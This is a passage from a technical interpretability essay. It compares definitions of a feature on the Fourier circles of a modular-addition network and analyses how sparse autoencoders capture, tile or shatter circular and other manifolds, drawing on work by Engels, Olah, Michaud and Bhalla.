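The frequencies give one line and 56 planes for p = 113, and two lines and five planes for p = 12. In the second case, frequency 6 gives one of the lines because its sine component, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a.

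A plane with k between 0 and p/2 cannot be divided further, because a shift by 1 turns every line in it to a new position. This is also true of the four-point square, which turns by 90° with each step. So the square is one irreducible representation, even though it can be separated into two independent coordinates.

No axis within a plane is privileged, because turning the axes by an angle φ changes the coordinates to cos(wa − φ) and sin(wa − φ) but leaves the matrix for each shift the same. The planes themselves are fixed. Shifts rotate the planes of the five key frequencies at different rates, so any subspace that every shift maps to itself is a sum of some of these planes. Symmetry under shifts therefore gives exactly five features.

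Counting the subspaces that shifts map to themselves gives five features even if the two vectors that carry a frequency's cosine and sine differ in length or aren't perpendicular. This may happen in a trained network, and the points then lie on an ellipse. It can affect the result of the rotation-only independence test, but shifts still map each subspace to itself. The two vectors only have to be linearly independent, which Fuentes and colleagues checked numerically for all five frequencies.

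Irreducibility also depends on which numbers we allow. If we combine the coordinates into one complex number z = cos(wa) + i sin(wa), a shift multiplies z by cos w + i sin w. Over the complex numbers, each plane splits into two one-dimensional representations, one multiplied by this factor and the other by its conjugate, cos w − i sin w. Fuentes and colleagues use a complex coordinate for each key frequency when they measure how closely the network follows ideal multiplication. But a complex coordinate still takes up two real dimensions of the activations. Because the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are real vectors with real weights, it makes sense to count real dimensions when using a dictionary method.

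The answer also depends on the choice of group. Like shifts, multiplying every residue by the same non-zero number m respects addition, since ma + mb = m(a + b). It moves the circle at frequency k to frequency mk. If we add these multiplications to the group, then for prime p all the circles together form a single irreducible representation, with 112 dimensions for p = 113. A network that keeps only five circles lacks this larger symmetry, which is a reason to use only shifts.

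### One subspace for each kind of change

Under a related definition, the five circles are one feature. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) starts from the changes that can happen in the world. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Horizontal position, vertical position and colour each wrap around after N steps. The group of all changes is a *direct product* of three subgroups, which means that every change is a unique combination of one element from each, and changes from different subgroups give the same result in either order.

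A representation is *disentangled*, in their sense, if it meets three conditions.

1. Each change in the world has a matching change in the representation.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change.
3. The representation splits into subspaces, each of which responds to only one subgroup.

A disentangled representation is *linearly* disentangled if the group's transformations also act on it linearly. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) defines linear disentanglement the same way, with a separate vector subspace for each subgroup.

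Higgins and colleagues put each property of the grid object on its own Fourier circle, so every change is a rotation in one of three planes. They allow a subspace to have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes. This was disputed at the time because most earlier methods assumed each property should have a single coordinate.

For prime p, the group of shifts is not a direct product of smaller groups. All five circles respond to this group, so together they form a single ten-dimensional subspace. For p = 12, the group is a direct product of a group of order 3 and one of order 4. The circle at frequency 4 responds only to the first factor and the circle at frequency 3 only to the second, so they count as two features. The circle at frequency 1, an ordinary clock face, responds to both factors, so it is entangled relative to this decomposition. Its angle, 30a degrees, is the difference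 between the other two circles' angles, 120a and 90a degrees.

Higgins and colleagues suggest that cyclic groups may decompose for all non-prime N, and give N = 4 as an example, but the cyclic group of order 4 does not decompose. A shift by 1 modulo 4 takes four steps to return to the start, and a direct product of two groups of order 2 has no element that does. A cyclic group decomposes only if its order has at least two different prime factors, as 12 does and 4, 8 and 9 do not. Under this corrected rule, the four-point square has one subspace, which agrees with the irreducible representations.

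Any definition of this kind requires someone to specify which changes matter. Higgins and colleagues take the decomposition as given and suggest that an agent could discover a useful one by acting in the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. Specifying the changes is easy in modular addition, where a researcher knows the group and can shift every input, but it is often unclear what the equivalent of a shift would be for a language model's features.

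### Rays, continuity and privileged axes

The early paper by Engels and colleagues prompted Chris Olah of Anthropic to reconsider what interpretability researchers mean by a linear representation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates two claims that his team had treated as one. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, and it allows features with several dimensions.

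Scaling a point of a multidimensional feature traces out a *ray*, the half-line from zero through that point. A Fourier circle has one ray for each residue. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a researcher who cares only about residue 5 can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. The five circles together also give one ray for each residue, in ten dimensions. If the circles are the same size, the rays for two residues that differ by 16 have a cosine similarity of 0.52, because those residues are close together on three of the circles.

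We could therefore describe the same embedding as 113 one-dimensional features. Olah objects to this kind of description because the rays are not privileged, and a continuous feature would have infinitely many of them. He proposes two considerations in favour of calling something a single multidimensional feature. The first is continuity, for instance if the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The second is the lack of a *privileged basis*, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describe it especially naturally.

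No pair of axes within a circle is privileged, which supports treating the circle as a unit. When there are several circles, only the frequency planes keep the shifts separate, so those planes are privileged.

Continuity is harder to apply. No input lies between residues 5 and 6, and frequencies 14 and 127 agree on every whole number but not at 5.5, so the network's behaviour on residues doesn't settle where 5.5 would go. Each residue also has different neighbours on different circles. At frequency 14, the points next to a are a + 8 and a − 8, but at frequency 35 they are a + 42 and a − 42. A small step around one circle is therefore a large jump on another, which fits five separate circles better than one smooth ten-dimensional object. Olah says he isn't confident that any of these definitions will last.

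### One frequency at a time inside the network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use frequency as the unit of analysis. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, grouped the hidden neurons by their main frequency and studied each group as a single geometric object. Their starting point is that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that differ from neuron to neuron.

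If φ = ψ in every neuron of the group, the angle-addition identity turns this into

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

so two numbers determine the input to every neuron, however many neurons there are. These two numbers are the sum of the two embedded points, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, four numbers are necessary, namely the cosine and sine of both wa and wb. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for a and one for b.

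The measurements matched these two shapes. In transformers and in a simple network that added the two embeddings, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a frequency group. In a network that received the embeddings side by side, four dimensions each explained about a quarter of the variance.

On the torus, a and b are independent, so the four-dimensional feature is separable into two circles. Shifting a alone turns one circle and leaves the other fixed, so the feature is also disentangled. The disc is not separable, at least in the continuous limit, because a distribution that looks the same from every angle has independent coordinates only if it is Gaussian, and the disc's is not. Shifting a alone also has no consistent effect on the disc, because the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) share one point but would have to move to different points. Adding the embeddings therefore turns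 two features into one, so even at a single frequency the count depends on the layer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also challenge the distinction between the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms. The pizza algorithm starts from the disc, but they found the disc in a published clock network as well. They compared the phases in trained networks, 703 of each type by the count in their appendix, and found transformers with ordinary and constant attention almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in practice. Their theorem alone can't establish this, because its formula for a neuron omits the products of waves in a and b that the clock requires. The conclusion depends on how well the formula fits trained networks, and they tested only one modulus. The embeddings contain the same circles whether or not the conclusion is right.

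### Splitting a feature by intervention

The alternative definition that Engels and colleagues drafted asks which parts of the activations determine the model's answer. Let M be the rest of the network after the chosen layer, and let h extract a result from its output, such as the top-scoring answer. A projection P, which keeps the part of an activation vector lying in some subspace, defines a *representation space* if

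h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

for every pair of prompts with activations x and x′. In words, replacing only the P part of x with the P part of x′ always changes the answer to the one for x′. A representation space is *minimal* if no other has fewer dimensions.

One of the five circles alone fails this test. In the ideal algorithm with equal weight on all five waves, consider replacing the circle at frequency 14 in both number embeddings, where the new answer is one higher than the old one. The old answer scores 4.71, with 4 from the four unchanged circles and 0.71 from the replaced one. The new answer scores −1.68, so the algorithm still gives the old answer.

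There are 560 cases of this kind, from five circles and 112 possible differences between the two answers. Direct calculation gives the following results.

| Top answer after replacing one circle | Cases out of 560 |
|---|---|
| Old answer | 352 |
| New answer | 10 |
| Some other answer | 198 |

The ten exceptions occur where one circle accounts for most of the separation between two answers. Answers that differ by 16 nearly coincide on the circles at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, so replacing only the circle at frequency 52 makes the new answer score higher than the original, 4.24 to 3.35.

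The same calculation shows that no set of two, three or four circles passes for every pair of prompts, so among sets of whole circles, only all five together form a representation space. By this test they are one ten-dimensional feature. Smaller sets fail because each circle contributes to the same total, so the unchanged ones interfere, and this has nothing to do with statistical dependence.

Engels and colleagues were aware of such interference. In their experiments on language models, they replaced the circle and also set the rest of the activation to its average. When the rest is averaged, each of the five circles passes on its own in the ideal algorithm, because its wave peaks only at the correct answer. But a single wave separates the top two answers by so little that a small error can change the result.

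The definition of a *reducible* representation space has a further problem. It requires two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, that add up to P and satisfy

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

Suppose nothing outside P affects the output, as in the ideal algorithm. If we take the P₁ part from one prompt and the P₂ part from another, reducibility requires each part to determine the answer, which is impossible if the prompts have different answers. Read literally, the definition makes every representation space in this algorithm irreducible.

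The equation is more useful if P₁ and P₂ don't have to be representation spaces. It then tests whether we can run the network on each part separately and add the outputs. Different frequencies pass this test because the last step of the algorithm is a sum over frequencies.

The cosine and sine of one circle fail as separate features. Keeping only the cosines of both inputs gives candidate c a score of cos(wa)cos(wb)cos(wc), and keeping only the sines gives −sin(wa)sin(wb)cos(wc). Their sum is cos(w(a+b))cos(wc), the cosine half of the correct score, which already failed for 5 + 4 modulo 7. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because the split always loses the products between the two axes, and only candidates near the two ends of a single line can then get the highest score.

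This relaxed test gives five features, matching the irreducible representations. In a trained network, the match can only be approximate. In the modulo-113 transformer, 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula, so running the circles separately would lose some of what those neurons compute.

### Direct sum or tensor product?

Engels and colleagues say that, for a network that multiplies elements of a group, their definition matches the group-theoretic one, "specifically, reducibility into a tensor product representation". The textbook notion uses a *direct sum* instead. A reducible representation of a finite group, over the real or complex numbers, splits into smaller ones that act side by side, so their dimensions add, and five planes make ten dimensions. Their condition P₁ + P₂ = P also describes a sum of this kind.

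The coordinates of a *tensor product* are all the products of a coordinate from one representation with a coordinate from the other, so the dimensions multiply. The tensor product of the circles at frequencies 14 and 35 has four dimensions and contains circles at frequencies 49 and 21, neither of which the network uses. Over the complex numbers, taking tensor products adds frequencies, so frequency 42 is the tensor product of frequencies 14 and 28. Every frequency can be written this way in many ways, so every frequency would be reducible in this sense. "Tensor product" therefore looks like a mistake for "direct sum".

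Higgins and colleagues use both terms in the standard way. By their definition, a tensor product in which both factors change is an entangled feature, like the clock face modulo 12.

### The verdicts compared

The table gives the number of features under each definition. The column for separate runs uses the relaxed version of the intervention test. For latitude and longitude, the symmetry columns depend on the group. On a flat map, moves north and moves east form separate subgroups, which gives two features. On a globe, the result of rotations about different axes depends on their order. Higgins and colleagues point out that the group of three-dimensional rotations therefore does not split by axis, which leaves position on the globe as one feature. The last column depends on the task, since finding the more northerly of two towns takes only latitude, while finding the distance between them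 takes both coordinates.

| Case | Statistical independence | Irreducible representations | One subspace per subgroup | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle, p = 113 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five circles, p = 113 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Four-point square, p = 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latitude and longitude | 2 if independent | 2 on a flat map, 1 on a globe | 2 on a flat map, 1 on a globe | depends on the task |

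Only the single circle gets the same count in every column, which makes it the least disputable test for a sparse autoencoder.

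## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a single circle?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to describe a circle using individual directions. If every angle is equally likely, rotating the whole dictionary within the circle's plane changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty. The training loss therefore doesn't favor any pair of axes, and two training runs may produce different directions for the same circle.

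Some shapes other than the circle favour particular directions. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) combined a horizontal feature with a vertical one, each of random size and sign, so that the data filled a square. They wanted the SAE to return these two directions, but it almost always returned the diagonals. Readers of the post pointed out that nothing in the data distinguishes the original axes, and that diagonal atoms can rebuild the points with smaller weights. For a square running from −1 to 1 on each axis, direct calculation gives an average total weight of 1.00 for four atoms along the axes and 0.94 for four along the diagonals. On a circle of radius 1, four atoms at right angles need an average total weight of 1.27 whichever way they point.

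### Two atoms or ten

Engels and colleagues trained two SAEs on points spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 in the plane. One SAE had two dictionary atoms and the other had ten. Both used a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 and 20,000 training steps.

When the SAE had two atoms, both were active on every point, and its constant vector shifted the rebuilt circle. When it had ten, the constant vector was close to zero, the atoms spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active on each point.

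The shift is necessary because an SAE's weights cannot be negative. Non-negative combinations of two directions fill only the wedge between them, which is always less than half the plane. A circle centred on zero extends beyond any such wedge, so two atoms cannot rebuild it on their own. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (Hare and Song, 2015) restates the general rule that non-negative combinations need at least n + 1 vectors to reach every point of an n-dimensional space. A plane therefore needs three atoms, for instance at 120° to each other.

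A constant vector solves this problem by moving the circle into the wedge. For example, with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the constant vector (−1, −1), the point at angle θ gets the weights 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. Residue 5 modulo 7, at (−0.223, −0.975), gets the weights 0.777 and 0.025. The two weights add up to 2 on average over the circle. No other pair of atoms gives a lower average total, because an exact code with atoms separated by an angle γ needs an average total of at least 2/sin γ, which is never below 2.

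The two-atom solution is called *capture*, in which a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape and is used for every point on it. The ten-atom solution is called *tiling*, in which different atoms cover different regions. Capture is closer to what we want from a dictionary, since the two atoms at least span the right plane, although their directions within it are arbitrary. A researcher who looks at the ten atoms one by one sees separate detectors for different ranges of angle.

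### The cost of a point on the circle

Hare and Song also prove that among any five vectors in a plane, at least one is a non-negative combination of the others. Any dictionary for the plane with five or more atoms therefore contains four that can produce every point the whole dictionary can. The extra atoms can still lower the sparsity penalty by reducing the sum of the weights.

We can think of the weights as distances walked along the atoms' directions from the centre to a target point on the circle. The target is at distance 1 from the centre, so the weights sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if an atom points straight at the target. With more atoms, the nearest ones point closer to the target, so the total distance is shorter.

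We can calculate the size of this saving by placing m atoms of length 1 evenly around the circle and building each point from the nearest atom on each side.

1. Neighbouring atoms are an angle δ = 2π/m apart. A point at angle θ past the first atom needs weight sin(δ − θ)/sin δ on that atom and sin θ/sin δ on the next.
2. These two weights add up to cos(θ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2). The total is 1 at an atom and highest halfway between two atoms. For m = 4 the halfway total is 1.41.
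3. Averaging over θ from 0 to δ gives

mean sum of weights = (m/π)·tan(π/m)

The result is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. For m atoms, the excess over 1 is close to π²/(3m²), so doubling m cuts this excess by about three quarters.

A standard SAE can produce these weights exactly only when m = 4. For each atom, its encoder computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. On a circle, each atom's response is therefore part of a cosine wave, with a smooth peak. The weights in step 1 have a sharp peak at each atom unless the atoms are 90° apart, as they are when m = 4. Each weight is then the cosine of the angle between the point and the atom, with negative values replaced by zero.

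With more than four atoms, the encoder can get a smaller penalty only with some error. The table shows the possible gain when all atoms are alike and evenly spaced, and λ = 0.1. The last two columns use the width and height of the atoms' response that minimise the total loss.

| Atoms | Mean sum of weights, exact two-neighbour code | Arc on which each atom is active | Lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
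| 4 | 1.273 | about 175° | 0.122 |
| 8 | 1.055 | about 120° | 0.110 |
| 24 | 1.006 | about 37° | 0.099 |
| No limit | 1 | shrinks towards 0° | 0.0975 |

An SAE that doesn't represent the circle has a loss of 1. The first four atoms remove 88% of it, and the next twenty remove only another 2%. The limit in the last row is above zero because reconstructing the circle always incurs some penalty. The loss is lowest when the SAE shrinks the circle to radius 0.95, which leaves an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095.

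Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ran the experiment with dictionaries of several sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 atoms. (A *manifold* is a smooth shape such as a circle or the surface of a sphere.) As the dictionary grew, each atom was active on a shorter arc, and the loss fell slightly. They found that a circle can take up dozens of atoms before the loss levels off, which fits the calculation.

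### Other penalties and separate points

An SAE's incentive to tile the circle with many atoms depends on how it measures sparsity. Engels and colleagues' argument for tiling assumes a penalty on the *number* of active atoms. If one atom in a two-atom code were often inactive, the points where it was inactive would lie on a line, and the feature would be a mixture, which their definition of an irreducible feature excludes. Both atoms must therefore be active almost all the time, and the penalty counts both. A larger dictionary can represent each point with a single atom.

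If each point on the circle uses only its nearest atom, direct calculation gives a mean squared error of 0.18 with four atoms, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. With a penalty of 0.1 per active atom, this code has a lower total of error and penalty than an exact code with two active atoms once the dictionary has at least six atoms for the circle.

Some SAEs cap the number of active atoms instead of penalising them. If the cap is one, each atom added to the dictionary reduces the error. If the cap is two, four atoms are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, so adding more can't reduce the error further. In practice the cap applies to the whole input, so atoms used for other features count towards it too.

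A circle in a modular-addition network has only p points, so a dictionary with p atoms can give each residue its own atom. With suitable constants, the encoder activates each atom on only one residue, which rebuilds every point exactly with a total weight of 1. A standard encoder can produce this code for any p, unlike the two-neighbour code for a continuous circle. The result is a lookup table of residues, in which no atom shows that the residues lie on a circle or that adding 1 is a rotation.

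### Do networks themselves divide circles into pieces?

Chris Olah and Josh Batson raised the concern about continuous features before these experiments, asking in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* what a network does when its features lie on a manifold. Their motivating example was a vision network that detects curves. The network could have stored a curve's orientation as a sine and a cosine, but earlier work had found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations.

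Their toy model places a large number of features around a circle. Each data point has a random angle θ and a random magnitude, here written r. The feature at angle φ takes the value

r·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ is within ℓπ/2 of θ, and zero otherwise. The number ℓ is a length scale, which sets how finely the network has to distinguish positions. A small network must compress this list of values and rebuild it. With ℓ = 1, each feature responds over half the circle, exactly like one atom of the four-atom code. Smaller values of ℓ give narrower responses.

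Olah and Batson call what they saw "emergent discretization" and speculate that this may be what researchers mean by features. They describe the results as extremely preliminary and warn that the pattern at the smallest length scale may come from a failure of training.

The toy model is an ordinary network, not an SAE, but it helps in judging whether an SAE describes a network accurately. If a network divides orientation among ten neurons, a dictionary with ten atoms may be accurate. The later layers of a modular-addition network instead multiply and combine the cosine and sine of each circle, so an SAE that divides such a circle into ranges of angle adds structure that isn't in the network.

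In the same set of notes, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic address the related problem of choosing a dictionary's size. They generated data from a known number of one-dimensional features, then measured how much information was needed to describe the dictionary and its weights. The best tradeoff between that information and the reconstruction error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. A continuous circle has no true number of atoms, so this method has no correct dictionary size to find for it.

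### When one manifold crowds out other features

An SAE has a limited number of atoms, and those it spends on a circle are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that each atom serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of atoms assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. The nᵢ add up to N, the size of the dictionary. The best allocation gives each new atom to the feature where it would most reduce the loss, weighted by how often that feature is active.

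A single atom can fully represent a feature that is either on or off, so adding a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all features are like this, an SAE with N atoms learns the N most common ones. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as atoms are added. An SAE can then reduce its loss more by using extra atoms on a common manifold than by learning a rare feature.

To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a feature with n atoms is n to the power −β. A large α means frequencies fall off quickly. If β is small, the loss on a manifold falls slowly as atoms are added, so extra atoms keep reducing it.

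- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), so the share of atoms that find a new feature shrinks towards zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 0.73, and a dictionary ten times larger finds only 5.4 times as many features. One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In one simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold, and its β was much smaller than α. An SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features, and nearly all the other atoms went to the manifold.

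A circle is unlikely to have this effect. In the two-neighbour code, the part of the penalty that extra atoms can still remove falls as 1/m², which corresponds to a β of about 2. A real encoder benefits more slowly from extra atoms, but the table still shows little room for improvement after 24. If the most common feature in the simulation were a circle, the same allocation rule would give it a few thousand atoms by the time the SAE had found 3 million features.

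Higher-dimensional shapes have much more surface to cover. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres and measured a power-law exponent β of roughly 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the SAEs used at least 10,000 atoms without the loss levelling off. The power law cannot continue forever, because at λ = 0.1 the loss on a sphere of radius 1 cannot fall below 0.0975, the same floor as for a circle.

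### Circles that vary in size

All these circles and spheres are hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAE stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, or four for a circle. They think the SAE had settled on a set of axes, with one atom for each direction along each axis. They saw the same with a second type of SAE that has a different activation function and penalty.

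The encoder probably explains this. The four-atom code needs no constant in the encoder, so doubling a point's distance from the centre doubles its weights, as it should. Responding to a narrower range of angles requires a negative constant, which is the same for points at every distance. In the eight-atom solution from the table, an atom is active within 60° of its own direction for points at distance 1. At distance 2 this widens to about 76°, and at distance 0.5 the atom is never active.

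Michaud and colleagues consider variation in distance the more realistic case, and call it probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime. It also fits Anthropic's view that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A modular-addition network's embedding is an exception, because each residue has one fixed vector and so no range of intensities. Its circles are hollow, which gives an SAE a stronger incentive to tile them than to tile a circle whose intensity varies.

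### Evidence from SAEs trained on real networks

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real networks are in the harmful regime, because they know neither α nor β. To estimate α, they sorted the atoms of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often each was active. The frequencies fell off with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, if each atom corresponds to one feature.

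That reading doesn't match their formula, in which the slope is −(1 + α). Slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 would give α values of −0.43 and −0.26, which would put the SAEs in the harmless regime for any positive β. Neither reading is a reliable estimate of α, though, because tiling itself changes how often atoms are active. Michaud and colleagues also mention a more speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size.

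Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling more directly by measuring the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few atoms had a similarity very close to 1. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the nearest neighbour of each such atom was never active. In an SAE trained on the vision network Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had very close neighbours, though these may have been duplicates.

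This check can detect only fine tilings. When atoms are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only if there are at least 26 atoms. With eight atoms, the similarity between neighbours is 0.71, which would not stand out, yet anyone reading the atoms one at a time would still miss the circle. The results are therefore evidence against huge numbers of atoms lying on one manifold, but not against coarse tiling.

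Coarse tiling does seem to occur. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that on representations of years, each of the most active atoms responds to a limited stretch of the manifold. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) finds that enlarging the dictionary reduces the error more slowly at layers where the activations are more curved and have more intrinsic dimensions. This is only a correlation, and because curvature and dimension vary together, it can't show how much of the slowdown is due to either. The paper proposes a mechanism for a different effect, a higher minimum error. A few active atoms span only a flat space, and a curved manifold bends away from it.

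## When are mixed circles kept whole, and when are they broken up?

A language model's activations rarely contain one circle on its own. The vector for a single token may add together a position on a weekday circle, a temperature, a tone and other features, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the sum. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and others at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a theory of how SAEs handle such sums and tests it on synthetic data and a language model.

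### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues' model closely resembles the superposition hypothesis as Engels and colleagues rewrote it. In the model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present in the input. If every manifold is a ray, this is the usual picture of features as directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to make the question precise, as Michaud and colleagues did in their argument about how SAEs allocate atoms. They don't claim that real networks fit it exactly.

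A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension, k, is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle specifies a point on it, and embedding dimension 2.

A sum of points from two circles lies on neither circle, and the set of all such sums is a torus. Some dictionaries store landmark points instead of directions and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues prove that these landmarks can't lie near the separate circles. For two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, every landmark is at least distance 1 from each circle, minus the fitting error. The landmarks have to cover the torus, so marking every combination of eight positions on each circle takes 64 landmarks. A dictionary of directions needs only 16 atoms,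 because their contributions add.

In the synthetic experiments, circles come and go independently, unlike those in a modular-addition embedding.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

In the paper, *capture* means that at most k atoms (two for a circle), with the weights the encoder gives them, rebuild every point to within a chosen error.

Any other solution that reconstructs the manifold well is tiling, which takes two forms. Under *shattering*, each atom has its own region. For example, eight atoms might each cover a 45° arc, so the active atom changes from one arc to the next. Under *dilution*, several atoms are active at any point, their regions overlap heavily, and no small group accounts for the whole circle. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution worse for interpretability because the atoms follow no simple organising principle.

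Captured atoms are active together, shattered atoms exclude each other, and a diluted group contains pairs of both kinds. An appendix defines a score as the average over all pairs, where a pair counts as +1 if its atoms tend to be active together and −1 if they exclude each other. The score is close to +1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering and in between for dilution, though the paper sets no numerical threshold.

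The four-atom code for a single circle, with atoms at right angles and non-negative weights, doesn't fit any of these categories well. Its four pairs of neighbouring atoms are active together and its two pairs of opposite atoms never are, which gives a score of (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. It spans the right plane and rebuilds the circle exactly, but it has twice as many atoms as capture allows.

### The recovery theorem

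The theorem gives three conditions under which an idealised decoder will capture a manifold.

1. Some group of k atoms spans exactly the manifold's flat space.
2. The dictionary's *coherence* μ is below 1/(2k − 1). Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, so a low value means that all of them are close to perpendicular.
3. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

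The idealised decoder then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. The constant grows as μ approaches its limit.

For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so the lines through any two atoms must be more than 70.5° apart. For k = 3, the limit on μ is 1/5.

The 1/3 limit follows from a short argument. Suppose a point on the circle had two different codes, each with two atoms. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most four atoms that adds up to zero. Scale this combination so that its largest weight is 1. Along the direction of the atom with that weight, the other three can contribute at most 3μ, which is less than 1 when μ is below 1/3, so they can't cancel it. Each point therefore has only one two-atom code. With k atoms in each code, there are up to 2k − 1 others, so the limit becomes 1/(2k − 1). The argument doesn't extend to codes with many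 active atoms. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions always has several ways to write the same vector, so low error alone can't establish capture.

The second condition already excludes tiling within the plane. Three lines in a plane are at best 60° apart, which gives a coherence of 0.5, so only two atoms can lie in the circle's plane. The theorem therefore implies that two well-placed atoms will be used if no other atom competes with them. It doesn't guarantee that training will place them there, and in the single-circle experiments training often added more atoms.

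### Why the theorem doesn't cover ordinary encoders

The idealised decoder is *orthogonal matching pursuit*. It repeatedly picks the atom best aligned with what remains of the input, refits the weights of all the atoms picked so far, and subtracts their combined contribution from the input. The weights can be negative. For example, with atoms at (1, 0) and (0, 1), it codes residue 5 modulo 7 as −0.975 on the second atom and −0.223 on the first. A trained encoder computes all its weights at once and replaces negative values with zero. With the same two atoms and no added constants, it would give this residue no weight on either atom.

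For a single circle, an SAE can solve this problem with a constant vector that moves the circle into the wedge between its two atoms. This doesn't work well in a mixture, because the SAE adds the constant to every input, so both atoms have to be active just to cancel it when the circle is absent. With dozens of circles, most of the atoms active on any given input would only be canceling constants.

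Without the constant, non-negative weights require at least three atoms in the plane, but three atoms exceed the coherence limit. So a dictionary that satisfies the theorem has too few atoms in the plane for an ordinary encoder to represent a circle centred on zero.

A circle that lies to one side of zero is easier to represent with non-negative weights. If its points share a component perpendicular to its plane, and that component is present only when the circle is, three atoms can form a cone that contains the whole circle. If the circle has radius 1 and the shared component has length √2, the three atoms can be exactly perpendicular. Every point then has non-negative weights on the same three atoms, and the theorem's conditions hold with k = 3. Weekday tokens may well share such a component, since they have more in common than their place in a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues centre every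 manifold in their synthetic data on zero, which excludes this case.

The theorem also considers only one manifold at a time. If four circles are present, their sum lies in an eight-dimensional space, and the same argument requires a coherence below 1/15, or 0.067. The synthetic test uses 512 atoms in 128 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard lower limit on coherence, is √((512 − 128)/(128 × 511)) = 0.077 for a dictionary of that size, so no such dictionary can meet the condition for four circles at once. The theorem therefore can't predict capture in this case, but capture may still be possible, because matching pursuit often succeeds well beyond the range where success is guaranteed.

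### Forty-eight manifolds in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built their synthetic test from eight kinds of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, centred and rescaled them to the same average size, and placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point is the sum of points from four of the 48 manifolds, chosen at random, plus a little noise. The six circles originally differ only in radius, so after rescaling they are all hollow circles of radius 1, the kind that most favours tiling by an SAE.

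They trained nine SAEs on two million data points, each with a different cap on the number of active atoms, from 3 to 25. To score an SAE on a manifold, they selected a few of its atoms, kept their weights from the mixed input, and measured the share of variance in the manifold's true contribution that those atoms reconstructed. A score near 1 with k atoms means that those k atoms capture the manifold.

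The average score peaked with a cap of about four active atoms. Unrelated manifolds shared atoms when the cap was lower, and a higher cap moved the SAE into dilution, with many redundant atoms active at each point.

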